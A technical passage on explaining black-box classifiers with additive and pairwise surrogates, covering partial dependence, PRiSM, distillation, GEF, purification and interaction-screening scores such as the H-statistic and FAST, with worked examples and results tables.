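An average can completely hide a strong effect, as it did for x₃ in the Ishigami function. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) generated 1,000 observations in which the slope of the outcome on x₂ was +5 when x₃ was positive and −5 when it was negative. They trained a boosting machine on the data, and its partial dependence curve for x₂ was nearly flat. Gkolemis and colleagues used the same function to show that ALE also has this problem, because it averages the same opposing changes.

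Goldstein and colleagues propose plotting a separate curve for each row, calling these individual conditional expectation plots. In their example, one group of lines rises and another falls. Gkolemis and colleagues keep the single curve and add a band showing how much the local effects vary around it. A cut involves no averaging, so opposite slopes cannot cancel, but it shows only the slope at the anchor's value of x₃, not the other slope.

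A pairwise surrogate can represent this case. The surface for x₂ and x₃ is 5x₂ on one side of x₃ = 0 and −5x₂ on the other, and subtracting the flat main effects leaves it intact. When three variables interact, the same cancellation can make the surface for each pair flat.

### The log-odds scale

A classifier usually returns a probability p between 0 and 1. A sum of curves can fall outside this range, so analysts often decompose the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value. Adding a term to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, as in logistic regression.

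The scale also determines what counts as an interaction, so a plot has to be labelled with its scale. Suppose a person's log-odds of illness are −4 with neither of two risk factors, and each factor adds 2. The factors do not interact on the log-odds scale. The probability of illness is 0.02 with neither factor, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both. Adding the second factor raises the probability by 0.38 if the first is present and by 0.10 if it is not, so the same model has an interaction on the probability scale.

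Log-odds are infinite when a model returns a probability of exactly 0 or 1, as a random forest does when all its trees agree, so the analyst has to limit them before averaging. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 can also dominate an average. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 is 2.3 in log-odds, about the same as between 0.5 and 0.91.

### From separate effects to a readable classifier

Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2023), in *How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data*, turned such terms into a complete classifier. They call the approach PRiSM, for "partial responses in structured models", and a partial response is one of the curves or surfaces. It has four steps:

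1. Shift each variable so that its median is zero and divide it by its standard deviation.
2. Take the log-odds of the trained classifier and calculate every one-variable and two-variable term, using either cuts through the median or averages over the training rows. With P variables there are P(P + 1)/2 terms.
3. Evaluate each term on every training row, which gives a new table with one column per term.
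4. Fit a logistic regression to the true labels, with these columns as inputs and a lasso penalty. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and it sets many of them to exactly zero.

The extracted model is

log-odds = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ f̂ⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼ﹤ₖ βⱼₖ f̂ⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ),

where the β are the lasso's coefficients and most of the terms have usually dropped out. Every prediction is a sum of values that a reader can look up on the plots. With cuts, a variable's Shapley value on the log-odds scale also has a simple form, namely its own rescaled curve plus half of each rescaled surface that includes it.

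The tests included a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and a boosting machine of 100 trees. Neither returned a calibrated probability, so Walters and colleagues first fitted a logistic regression with the model's score as its only input. The log-odds are then a linear function of the score, so for the support vector machine the method decomposes the weighted kernel sum, apart from a shift and a change of scale.

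They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives test results for two small datasets, and the numbers in brackets show how many terms were kept. The diabetes data come from women of Pima heritage and have seven input variables. The German credit data have 24 input variables, which give 300 candidate terms.

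| Data and original model | Original AUC | Extracted with cuts | Extracted with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, support vector machine | 0.817 | 0.884 (5) | 0.896 (6) |
| Diabetes, boosting machine | 0.816 | 0.847 (8) | 0.881 (7) |
| German credit, support vector machine | 0.793 | 0.798 (13) | 0.803 (12) |
| German credit, boosting machine | 0.784 | 0.763 (10) | 0.791 (9) |

On a third dataset, from the Space Shuttle, every original and extracted model scored at least 0.997, and the models extracted from these two classifiers needed only two or three terms.

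The test sets were too small to confirm the apparently large gains on diabetes. Using McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the cases that only one of them gets right, Walters and colleagues found no significant difference at the 5% level between any pair of models on the real data. The confidence interval for the original support vector machine's AUC on diabetes runs from 0.749 to 0.884, which includes the AUC of the version extracted with cuts. Tests of this size also cannot establish that the models are equally good. The diabetes sample sizes are uncertain too, because the paper reports 532 complete records but a split of 314 for training and 268 for testing, which adds up to 582.

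Cuts and averages gave similar explanations in these tests. For a neural network trained on the German credit data, the two methods produced similar curves, and both selected an interaction between loan amount and loan duration. Averages also selected a second interaction, with a range a fifth as large as the first.

### Recovering a known structure

Synthetic data allow a stricter check because the correct terms are known. Walters and colleagues generated nine variables with values between 0 and 1, and several sets of noisy labels, each set depending on only two or three of the variables. In the XOR (exclusive or) task, the probability of a positive label is x₃ + x₄ − 2x₃x₄, which is high when one variable is high and the other low. The log-odds are zero whenever either variable is ½, and they average to zero over each variable. The correct model therefore has one surface and no curves.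 The table compares the number of terms that the lasso kept with the correct number.

| Task | Correct terms | Support vector machine, cuts | Support vector machine, averages | Boosting, cuts | Boosting, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| XOR | 1 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Logical AND | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The extracted models always included the relevant variables, but often included others as well. On XOR, the 14-term model extracted from the support vector machine had a test AUC of 0.671, the same as the best possible classifier. The 13 extra terms did not measurably worsen its predictions, but a reader of the plots would see 13 effects that are not in the true function.

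The terms for the irrelevant variables are mistakes if the plots are meant to explain the data, but they can be correct as a description of the trained model. A support vector machine trained on nine variables and noisy labels may well respond to all nine.

### A better classifier is not a more faithful one

PRiSM fits its lasso to the labels, not to the trained model's outputs. The terms take their shapes from the trained model, and the lasso uses the labels to choose which terms to keep and how large to make them. A higher AUC than the original's therefore shows that the extracted model is a better classifier, but it is a poor measure of how closely that model follows the original.

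The boosting machine in the XOR task is the clearest case. It scored 0.713 on its training data but 0.609 on the test data, because it had fitted noise. The single surface extracted from it with cuts scored 0.661 on the test data, and the confidence intervals of the two test scores do not overlap. The extraction had removed much of the noise. This helps someone who wants a good, readable classifier, but it would mislead an auditor who has to explain the boosting machine's actual decisions, because much of the noise that affected them is missing from the plot.

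Equal AUCs would not show that the surrogate reproduces the original model's output, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases relative to the labels. Two classifiers can make different mistakes and have the same AUC, and doubling every log-odds value leaves the AUC unchanged. Walters and colleagues report that the lasso's coefficients were close to one for all models on the real data, so the retained terms were roughly the same size as in the original model. However, this does not show how much of the original model's output came from the discarded terms.

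An analyst who wants a surrogate can fix this in the last step by regressing the trained model's log-odds, rather than the labels, on the same curves and surfaces.

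## Fitting the surrogate by regression on the model's outputs

Averaging builds each curve separately, without checking how closely the sum of the curves follows the trained model. Regression fits all the terms at once so that their sum follows the model as closely as possible. The analyst treats the queries and the model's outputs as an ordinary dataset, with the outputs as the labels. Machine learning researchers call this distillation, with the trained model as the "teacher" and the surrogate as the "student".

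### The objective

A pairwise surrogate has the form

g(x) = g₀ + Σⱼ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ),

where the last sum runs over the chosen pairs. Penalised least squares finds the terms that minimise

Σᵢ [f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − g(x⁽ⁱ⁾)]² + Σⱼ λⱼ ∫ gⱼ″(t)² dt,

together with a similar penalty on each surface. Minimising the squared errors alone would maximise R² on the query rows. In the penalty, gⱼ″ is the second derivative, which is large where the curve bends sharply, and λⱼ sets how heavily bending counts. With λⱼ at zero, the curve can be as wavy as its building blocks allow. A very large λⱼ makes it a straight line.

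A penalty is useful even though a trained model normally returns the same output for the same input. An additive surrogate cannot represent interactions, so they act like noise in the fit. Two people of the same age can receive different predictions because of interactions that no curve can express, and with few queries the age curve will bend to follow whichever of these differences happen to be sampled. A penalty reduces this, and so do more queries.

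Fitting the terms jointly matters most when the inputs are correlated. Summed partial dependence curves then fit the model less closely than the best additive surrogate does, as they did for 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. Least squares approaches the best surrogate as the analyst adds queries, provided the curves are flexible enough and the penalties are light. The fitted curves also share that surrogate's drawback, because they include whatever part of the interaction additive terms can fit.

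### Splines and boosted trees

A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials whose slope and curvature have no jumps where the pieces meet. In practice, the software writes each curve as a weighted sum of fixed bump-shaped functions, so that only the weights are unknown. The best weights then have an explicit formula,

β = (BᵀB + P)⁻¹ Bᵀy,

where each row of B holds the values of all the bumps at one query, y holds the model's outputs and P collects the penalties. Eight variables with ten bumps each need about 80 weights, however many queries there are. A surface uses products of bumps, so a single pair needs about 100 more.

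Boosted trees can produce the same kind of surrogate. The algorithm fits a small tree to the current errors, splitting only on x₁, and adds a fraction of that tree to the surrogate. It then does the same for each of the other variables and repeats the cycle many times. The fractions added for one variable sum to its curve, which is a step function. Trees that split on two chosen variables build a surface in the same way. These algorithms usually have no explicit penalty on bending, but limit it by using small trees and small fractions, stopping early, and averaging the results over several resampled sets of rows.

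Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, fit a straight line instead of a constant in each leaf of the tree, which reduces the jumps in the curves. Their algorithm fits the main effects, then fits surfaces to what remains, and repeats both stages for up to five rounds so that later rounds can pick up effects that earlier ones missed. They trained it on labels, but it could also be trained on a model's outputs.

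The published comparisons, which used neural networks as teachers, found little difference between spline and tree surrogates. However, one would expect splines to suit a Gaussian kernel machine, whose output is smooth, and trees to suit a tree ensemble, whose output jumps at its thresholds.

### Distilling risk scores

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used distillation to audit scores that police forces, courts and lenders assign to people. They had no access to the scoring models, only records of each person's characteristics, score and eventual outcome. They fitted one additive model with pairwise terms to the scores by least squares, and another to the outcomes. Subtracting one model's curve for a feature from the other's shows where the score overstates or understates risk relative to the outcomes. Two of the scores were not linear in the log-odds of the outcome,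 so the researchers first transformed those scores to make the relationship linear.

They tested the method on two scores whose input variables were public. The first, a simple score for weapon possession, gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. A surrogate fitted to 126,457 police stops with 40 variables recovered these points and gave zero to everything else. The second score came from the Chicago police, who had released 16 variables and said that the score used only eight. The surrogate gave importance to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex.

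The table shows the root mean squared error of several surrogates on each score. The random forest is not interpretable, but it shows roughly how much of the score a flexible model can reproduce from the same variables.

| Score and its range | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club, 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
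| Chicago police, 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Weapon possession, 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

For the lender's score, a surrogate with only single-variable curves closed 85% of the gap between the linear model and the forest. For the Chicago score, even the surrogate with pairwise terms performed much worse than the forest, perhaps because that score depends on three or more variables jointly.

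Even the best surrogate for COMPAS, the reoffending score, had an error of about 2 points on the ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 records lowered the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used information missing from the records. To test this, they checked whether the surrogate and the outcome model tended to make large errors on the same people, as they should if a missing variable affects both the score and the outcome. The correlation between the two sets of errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores.

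Missing inputs make the curves harder to interpret. The COMPAS surrogate assigned African Americans more risk than the outcomes supported, but its curve for race may partly reflect the effect of a missing variable that is correlated with race. An analyst who can query the model avoids this problem, because every query supplies all of the model's inputs.

### Distilling neural networks

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, compared distillation with averaging on five datasets, using neural networks with two layers of 512 units as the teachers. For classifiers, they fitted the surrogates to the log-odds. The table gives each surrogate's typical error against the network's own output, so only figures in the same row are comparable. For the last column, they averaged each variable's Shapley values at each value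 the variable takes, then added up the resulting curves.

| Dataset | Splines | Boosted trees | Partial dependence | Averaged Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Loan scores | 1.71 | 1.74 | 3.85 | 4.83 |
| Magic | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.17 | 2.15 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Credit applications | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The sum of partial dependence curves had more than twice the error of either distilled surrogate on the loan scores, but all the methods had almost the same error on the bike rentals and credit applications. Splines and trees gave similar results on every dataset. Tan and colleagues thought trees followed sudden changes better but produced slightly more jagged curves where data were sparse.

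The researchers also checked that the curves described the network and not simply the data. They trained a large and a small network on 50,000 samples from a known additive function, which the small network learned poorly. The surrogates followed both networks closely, with errors of about 0.08 and 0.14. The small network's curves departed from the true ones, as they should if they describe the network. In another test, the researchers added 1 to the recorded bike rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the network. A bump of that height appeared in the humidity curve.

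Adding interactions to the known function raised the surrogates' error to 0.35 and changed their curves in a predictable way. One new term was x₁x₂, with both variables uniform between −1 and 1. Its average over x₁ is zero at every value of x₂, so the curve for x₂ stayed the same. Another was |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|, whose average over x₃ is 1/(2|x₄| + 1). This average peaks at x₄ = 0, and the surrogates' curves for x₄ showed the added peak.

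In the bike rental data, demand peaks at 7–9 in the morning and 5–7 in the evening on working days, but around midday at weekends. A single curve for the time of day cannot show both patterns. Adding pairwise terms reduced the surrogate's error on the actual rental figures from 0.98 to 0.60, compared with 0.38 for the network itself.

A follow-up paper, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018; final version 2023), again found that distilled curves were generally the most accurate additive explanations. The paper acknowledges that this is unsurprising, because only distillation optimises for accuracy. Explanations that explicitly modelled interactions tended to be even more accurate, but machine learning practitioners in a user study made better use of the additive ones.

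### Explaining a forest without its training data

A certification body might receive a company's tree ensemble but not the private data behind it. In 2023, Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues, in *GAM Forest Explanation*, proposed a method for this situation called GEF, which works in four steps:

1. Rank the variables by gain and keep the top few. Most tree software stores, at every split, how much that split reduced the training error, and a variable's gain is the total over all its splits.
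2. Build a list of values for each variable from the thresholds at which the trees split it. Draw artificial inputs by picking one value per variable independently and at random, and record the forest's output for each.
3. Rank the pairs of retained variables and keep the top few.
4. Fit a spline surrogate to the recorded outputs, with one curve per retained variable and one surface per retained pair. A single penalty weight, chosen by cross-validation, applies to all of them.

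The thresholds are informative because training tends to place many of them where the output changes quickly. Lucchese and colleagues compared five ways of turning thresholds into query values. The table applies each method to a made-up forest that splits income at 20, 22, 24, 26, 60 and 100 thousand, using three query values for methods that let the user choose how many.

| Scheme | Rule | Query values |
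|---|---|---|
| All-Thresholds | Midpoints between neighbours, plus a point 5% of the range beyond each end | 16, 21, 23, 25, 43, 80, 104 |
| K-Quantile | Quantiles of the thresholds | such as 22, 24, 60 |
| Equi-Width | Evenly spaced points, ignoring where thresholds cluster | such as 38, 60, 82 |
| K-Means | Centres of clusters of thresholds | 23, 60, 100 |
| Equi-Size | Averages of equally large groups of neighbours | 21, 25, 80 |

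The main test used a known function of five variables, each uniform between 0 and 1:

x₁ + sin(20x₂) + a steep step at x₃ = 0.5 + ½[arctan(10x₄) − sin(10x₄)] + 2/(x₅ + 1).

The researchers trained a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees, with 32 leaves each, on 8,000 noisy examples, then queried it on 100,000 artificial inputs. On held-out examples from the original distribution, the surrogate predicted the ensemble's outputs with an R² of 0.986. It predicted the labels with an R² of 0.982, compared with 0.980 for the ensemble itself. The surrogate's curves matched the true ones except near the ends of their ranges.

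After the researchers added interactions between three pairs of variables, the surrogate's R² against the forest's outputs fell to 0.938. The forest still predicted the labels with an R² of 0.986, so it must have been close to the true function, which consists only of single-variable curves and pairwise interactions. A surrogate with the right three pairwise surfaces could therefore have matched the forest more closely, and the shortfall probably comes from the spline fit or the choice of queries.

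The test also favoured GEF, because the original inputs were independent of one another and GEF draws each input of a query independently. With correlated data, many of the queries would combine values that never occur together.

Equi-Size gave the lowest error for only some numbers of query values, and the schemes' errors were close, at roughly 0.080 to 0.087. Each surrogate was scored on queries from its own scheme, so part of any difference may reflect how hard those queries were to fit.

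### Ranking the pairs in GEF

Lucchese and colleagues tried four rules for ranking pairs. Pair-Gain adds the gains of the two variables. Count-Path counts the decision paths that contain both. Gain-Path does the same but weights each pair of splits by the smaller of their two gains. H-Stat uses Friedman's H-statistic, which compares partial dependence surfaces with the corresponding curves and requires many more queries.

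Five variables form ten pairs, and there are 120 ways to choose three of them as the true interactions. The researchers trained a forest for each choice and scored the rankings of the pairs by average precision. For each true pair, this measure takes the fraction of pairs ranked up to and including it that are true, then averages the three fractions. The score is 1 if the true pairs come first and 0.216 if they come last.

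The mean scores were 0.450 for Pair-Gain, 0.445 for Count-Path, 0.463 for Gain-Path and 0.457 for H-Stat. Shuffling the ten pairs at random would score 0.450 on average, so none of the rules did noticeably better than chance. The test may be part of the reason, because the forests may have had very little interaction to learn. The function added for each pair, as printed in the paper, varies only between 1.81 and 2, and two curves can reproduce almost all of it.

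### GEF on real data

The researchers also applied GEF to an ensemble that predicts the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, using a dataset of 21,263 materials with 81 variables each. With seven curves and no surfaces, the surrogate's error was within about 5% of the best they could reach, and adding eight surfaces improved it by only 2%. But the seven curves did not follow the forest very closely, since even the best error was about 9 degrees, measured against the forest on artificial queries. The forest's own error on real materials was 11.7 degrees. Using Equi-Size with 4,500 values per variable later reduced the surrogate's error considerably.

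The plots can still be useful. The curve for one variable, the weighted entropy of atomic mass, jumps near 1.1. For a material with a value of 1.062, the variable lowers the prediction, but the curve shows that with a slight increase it would raise the prediction instead. A Shapley value for the same material gives the size of the negative contribution but does not show the nearby jump. On census data, GEF explained income predictions with five curves and one surface. The curves had the same general shapes as plots of Shapley values, which, unlike GEF, required the data.

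GEF uses the forest's split thresholds and gains, so an auditor with only query access cannot use it. It has no counterpart for kernel machines, which have no split thresholds. Lucchese and colleagues tested it only on boosted ensembles and left tests on random forests and with users for later work.

### Dividing the output between curves and surfaces

Regression determines the sum of the terms much better than the individual terms. Effects can move between curves and surfaces without changing any prediction, as in the two versions of x₁x₂, so both versions have the same squared error. The division then depends on the penalties or on the order in which the algorithm fits the terms. Requiring every curve to average zero fixes only the constant. Requiring each surface to average zero over either variable at every value of the other removes the remaining freedom. Lengerich and colleagues impose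 this condition after fitting, in a step they call purification.

Suppose a surrogate for a risk score has two yes-or-no inputs, A and B, and the fit has put everything into the surface. People with both factors get 8 points, everyone else gets 0, and the two curves are flat. If the four combinations are equally common, purification goes as follows:

1. Average the surface over B. The result is 0 for people without A and 4 for people with A. Subtract these averages from the surface and add them to the curve for A. For people with A, the surface is now −4 without B and 4 with B.
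2. Average the new surface over A. The result is −2 without B and 2 with B. Move these averages to the curve for B.
3. The curve for A has a mean of 2. Move this to the constant.

The constant is now 2, and each factor's curve runs from −2 to 2. The surface is 2 for people with both factors or neither, and −2 for people with just one. Someone with both still scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, and someone with neither scores 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0. The purified plots show that each factor raises the score by 4 points on average, whereas the original plots suggested that neither factor mattered alone.

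Purifying a score that gives 8 points for having either factor or both produces the same two curves, with a constant of 6 and the signs of the interaction surface reversed. Lengerich and colleagues use this to show that "and" and "or", which look like different kinds of interaction, differ only in the constant and the sign of the interaction.

If the factors are correlated, the analyst has to repeat the steps, because moving the averages for B changes those for A. Suppose 40% of people have both factors, 40% have neither, and 10% have each factor alone. The averages must now use these frequencies, and the amounts to be moved shrink to 0.6 times their previous size each time. The constant ends at 3.2 and the curves still run from −2 to 2, but the surface is different.

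| Factors present | Frequency | Surface as fitted | Purified, equal frequencies | Purified, correlated frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| A only | 0.1 | 0 | −2 | −3.2 |
| B only | 0.1 | 0 | −2 | −3.2 |
| Both | 0.4 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |

Lengerich and colleagues prove that the procedure converges quickly for any table in which every combination has some weight. Hu and colleagues replace the repeated passes with a single regression, which fits two curves to the surface's values on the data rows. They then subtract the curves from the surface and add them to the main effects. For a surrogate, the query rows can be used in place of the data rows.

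Purification can change an explanation drastically. It significantly altered the main effects in the models that Lengerich and colleagues trained on the COMPAS data. After purification, the main effects of boosted trees of depth two agreed well with those of most other additive models, but not with those of an ensemble of single-split trees, which has no interactions to purify and gave many main effects the opposite sign. Fitting the curves before the surfaces reduces these changes but doesn't eliminate them. In Lengerich and colleagues' model of deaths in intensive care, purification substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen even though the algorithm had fitted that curve first. Purified curves can also be more jagged than the originals because they take on irregularities from the surfaces.

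### An exact solution for categorical inputs

In the last column of the table, every entry is 0.32 divided by the frequency of the combination, with a minus sign when only one factor is present. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* turns this pattern into a general formula. For a set A of variables and a chosen category zᵢ for each, the building block is

φ(x) = Πᵢ (1 if xᵢ = zᵢ, −1 if xᵢ is the last category, 0 otherwise) / p(x_A),

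where the product runs over the variables in A, and p(x_A) is the frequency of their combined values. When every combination of categories can occur, there are exactly as many blocks as combinations, and the decomposition is unique. The analyst finds the weights of the blocks by solving one system of linear equations, with no repeated passes. For a random forest with six inputs and 1,728 combinations, this took half a second.

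Real tables usually contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. A mushroom dataset with 22 variables, for example, has 8,124 rows out of about 10¹⁴ combinations. In that case, the method adds blocks one at a time, starting with main effects, and skips any block that the earlier ones can already reproduce on the observed rows. On the mushroom data, main effects alone reproduced a classifier's output almost perfectly. They gave an R² of 0.45 for a random forest trained on Connect-4 positions, and 0.003 for a neural network that classifies poker hands. The value of a poker hand depends on how its cards combine, so curves for single cards explain almost none of the variation in the network's output.

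Sparse data also allow several valid decompositions. If two yes-or-no inputs are equal in every row, an analyst can assign their whole effect to either one or divide it between them, and the predictions on the data stay the same. If the inputs differ but nobody answers yes to both, two curves can reproduce any output on the three remaining combinations, so a surface is redundant. The paper prefers the version without the surface because it is simpler. It attributes the ambiguity to the data rather than its method, and says that any additive decomposition of sparse categorical inputs has the same problem.

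Penalised regression returns a single answer, which hides this ambiguity. Suppose two numerical inputs are identical in every query row and have equal penalties. The bending penalty then splits the curved part of their effect equally between them, but does not determine how the straight-line part is split. The plots of their fitted effects therefore do not show which input the model uses. Partial dependence does show this, but only by querying the model on inputs unlike any in the data.

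## Deciding which pairwise interactions to include

An analyst building a pairwise surrogate has to choose which pairs to include, because 20 variables form 190 pairs and 100 variables form 4,950, which is too many surfaces to read and usually too many to fit well. Analysts commonly calculate a quick-to-compute score for every pair and fit surfaces only for the pairs with the highest scores. When the inputs are independent, adding a surface raises the surrogate's maximum R² by that pair's share of the output variance, so a good score should rank pairs in roughly the order of their shares. Some plausible scores don't, and the four that Lucchese and colleagues tried for GEF ranked pairs no better than chance.

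### The H-statistic

The best-known score comes from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It is the fraction of a pair's joint partial dependence that the two separate curves cannot reproduce:

H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PDₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²,

where i runs over the data rows and the analyst has shifted each partial dependence to average zero. The numerator measures the size of the pure interaction surface.

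In the earlier house-price example, the average predictions for a small house were 100 thousand in the suburb and 200 thousand in the centre. For a large house, they were 300 thousand in the suburb and 600 thousand in the centre. Subtracting the mean of 300 thousand gives the joint surface.

| House | Joint surface | Size curve | Location curve | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, suburb | −200 | −150 | −100 | 50 |
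| Small, centre | −100 | −150 | 100 | −50 |
| Large, suburb | 0 | 150 | −100 | −50 |
| Large, centre | 300 | 150 | 100 | 50 |

The squared remainders sum to 10,000 and the squares of the joint surface to 140,000, so H² is 0.07 and H is 0.27.

Suppose the same model's predictions also depend very slightly on the colour of the front door and whether the house number is odd. The four average predictions are 300.1, 299.9, 299.9 and 300.1. Neither variable has a main effect, so the interaction accounts for all the variation in these averages and H² is 1, the highest value possible in this example. Ranking by H therefore places an effect of 100 on a house worth 300,000 far above an effect of 50,000.

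The denominator causes this reversal. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, write the statistic as H² = 1/(1 + M/Δ), where Δ is the mean square of the remainder and M is that of the main effects. H depends only on the ratio of M to Δ, so strong main effects can hide a large interaction, and a negligible interaction can look strong when the main effects are also close to zero. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a boosted ensemble trained on a function whose only interaction was between x₁ and x₂, but the highest H values went to two pairs of variables that had no effect on the outcome. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, found many such false interactions in a random forest, and using the numerator alone removed most of them.

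Gao and Sun compared rankings by H² and by its numerator alone on twelve functions with known interactions, using the same XGBoost models for both. Ranking by H² placed 48% of the true pairs in the top 15, and ranking by the numerator placed 88% there. In one run with 435 pairs, the ten true pairs had the ten largest numerators, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H².

Friedman and Popescu foresaw the problem and suggested dividing by the variance of the model's total output instead. With independent inputs, this gives the share of that variance due to the pair's interaction, which is what someone building a surrogate needs.

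H has other weaknesses. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* notes that there is no agreed value above which an interaction counts as strong. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) adds that H can exceed 1 and that estimates from a subsample of rows can be unstable. Inglis and colleagues used 30 rows to calculate H for a model of cervical cancer risk. One pair had a moderately high score, but its partial dependence surface was flat.

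### Screening the additive surrogate's errors

Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), introduced a faster screen called FAST. They designed it for models trained on labels, but an analyst can apply it to a trained model's outputs in the same way:

1. Fit an additive surrogate and calculate its errors, f − g, on the query rows.
2. For each pair, place one cut on each variable, which divides the plane into four quadrants.
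3. Predict the average error in each quadrant and add up the squared errors that remain.
4. Try every combination of cuts and take the lowest sum as the pair's score. A lower sum means a stronger interaction.

FAST sorts each variable into a few bins and keeps running totals so that it can evaluate each combination of cuts quickly. Lou and colleagues used 8 bins in their experiments, and the current Python implementation, InterpretML's *measure_interactions*, uses up to 32 by default. This function also accepts starting predictions for each row, so an analyst can supply the additive surrogate's predictions there and use the trained model's outputs as the targets. FAST needs no queries to the trained model beyond those used to fit the curves.

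In the house example, the errors are the remainders of ±50, which the four quadrants reproduce exactly. The sum of squared errors falls by 10,000 for size and location but by only 0.04 for door colour and house number, so FAST ranks the pairs correctly.

Four constants approximate most surfaces crudely. The only interaction in the Ishigami function is 0.1(x₃⁴ − 19.48) sin x₁, and the best cuts, at x₁ = 0 and at x₃ ≈ 2.5 or −2.5, capture 28% of its variance. That still ranks the pair first, because cuts on the other two pairs capture nothing. However, such a score can badly underestimate the gain from fitting the full surface.

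Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 points from a function with 11 true pairs. It ranked ten true pairs first but placed a false pair ahead of the eleventh. Ranking becomes much harder with more variables. With 100 variables and 1,000 interactions of various orders, FAST needed about a million rows to reach an average precision above 0.7.

FAST can also give a high rank to a pair that doesn't interact if the main-effect curve for one of its variables fits badly. In one of Gao and Sun's tests, the data contained three true pairs, and the number of top-ranked pairs to keep was set by validation loss. Every run kept 20, the maximum allowed. Most of the false pairs included a variable with a main effect, and the pair's surface was helping to fit curvature that the variable's own curve had missed. An analyst should therefore make the curves flexible enough to capture the main effects before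 screening for pairs.

### Mixed finite differences

A more direct test uses the difference of differences from which accumulated local effects build their two-variable surfaces. For one row, with xⱼ moving from a to a′ and xₖ from b to b′, the mixed finite difference is

f(a′, b′, rest) − f(a′, b, rest) − f(a, b′, rest) + f(a, b, rest).

The difference is zero if the two variables do not interact. For the house prices, it is 600 − 300 − 200 + 100 = 200, which is how much more moving to the centre adds to the price of a large house than to that of a small one.

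Friedman and Popescu define an interaction between two numerical variables by the mixed partial derivative ∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ, whose mean square is above zero only if the variables interact. The derivative of a tree ensemble is zero almost everywhere, so an analyst needs finite differences with steps large enough to cross some of the trees' split thresholds, but very large steps can leave the region where there are data.

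The analyst must also choose whether to average the differences or their squares. Suppose f is x₁x₂x₃, where x₃ is −1 or 1 with equal chance. For steps of one unit in x₁ and x₂, the difference equals x₃, so its mean is 0 but its mean square is 1. The variables x₁ and x₂ interact, but their surface in a pairwise surrogate would be flat. A large mean square together with a flat partial dependence interaction suggests that a third variable is involved.

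Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, average such differences to explain single predictions. For each pair, they fix random sets of the other variables and use a t-test to check whether the mean difference is zero. They acknowledge that the test can wrongly discard a pair whose interaction averages to zero.

### Function trees

Friedman's function trees search for interactions of any order while fitting a surrogate. The root of the tree is a constant, and every other node holds a function of one variable. Each node's term is the product of the functions on the path from the root to that node, and the surrogate is the sum of all the terms. For example, a path through x₁ and then x₂ gives a term of the form f₁(x₁)f₂(x₂).

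The algorithm grows the tree one node at a time. At each step it tries attaching a function of each variable to each existing node, and keeps the combination that most reduces the squared error. It then refits all the functions in turn, and stops when the error on separate test data no longer falls. Partial dependence takes little computation for products of this kind, because averaging over a variable only requires replacing its functions with their means. Friedman uses this to calculate the strength of every main effect and interaction among up to four variables, defined as the term's standard deviation divided by that of the whole function.

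One of his examples contains the term 15(x₄ + 0.4)(x₅ − 0.6)(x₆ + 0.2), where all three variables average zero. The coefficient of x₄x₅ is 15(x₆ + 0.2), so the strength of the interaction between x₄ and x₅ depends on x₆. The coefficient averages 3, but it is −27 at x₆ = −2 and 33 at x₆ = 2. A list of pairwise strengths would show a weak interaction between x₄ and x₅, although they interact strongly in most rows.

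To test function trees as surrogates, Friedman trained models on 20,000 simulated observations of 30 variables. Ten of the variables affected the outcome, through main effects, six pairwise interactions and two three-way interactions, one among x₁, x₂ and x₃ and the other among x₄, x₅ and x₆. These ten and ten others had correlations of 0.5 with one another. He then fitted function trees to the models' outputs. The R² values below are converted from the errors he reports, which are relative to the standard deviation of the output.

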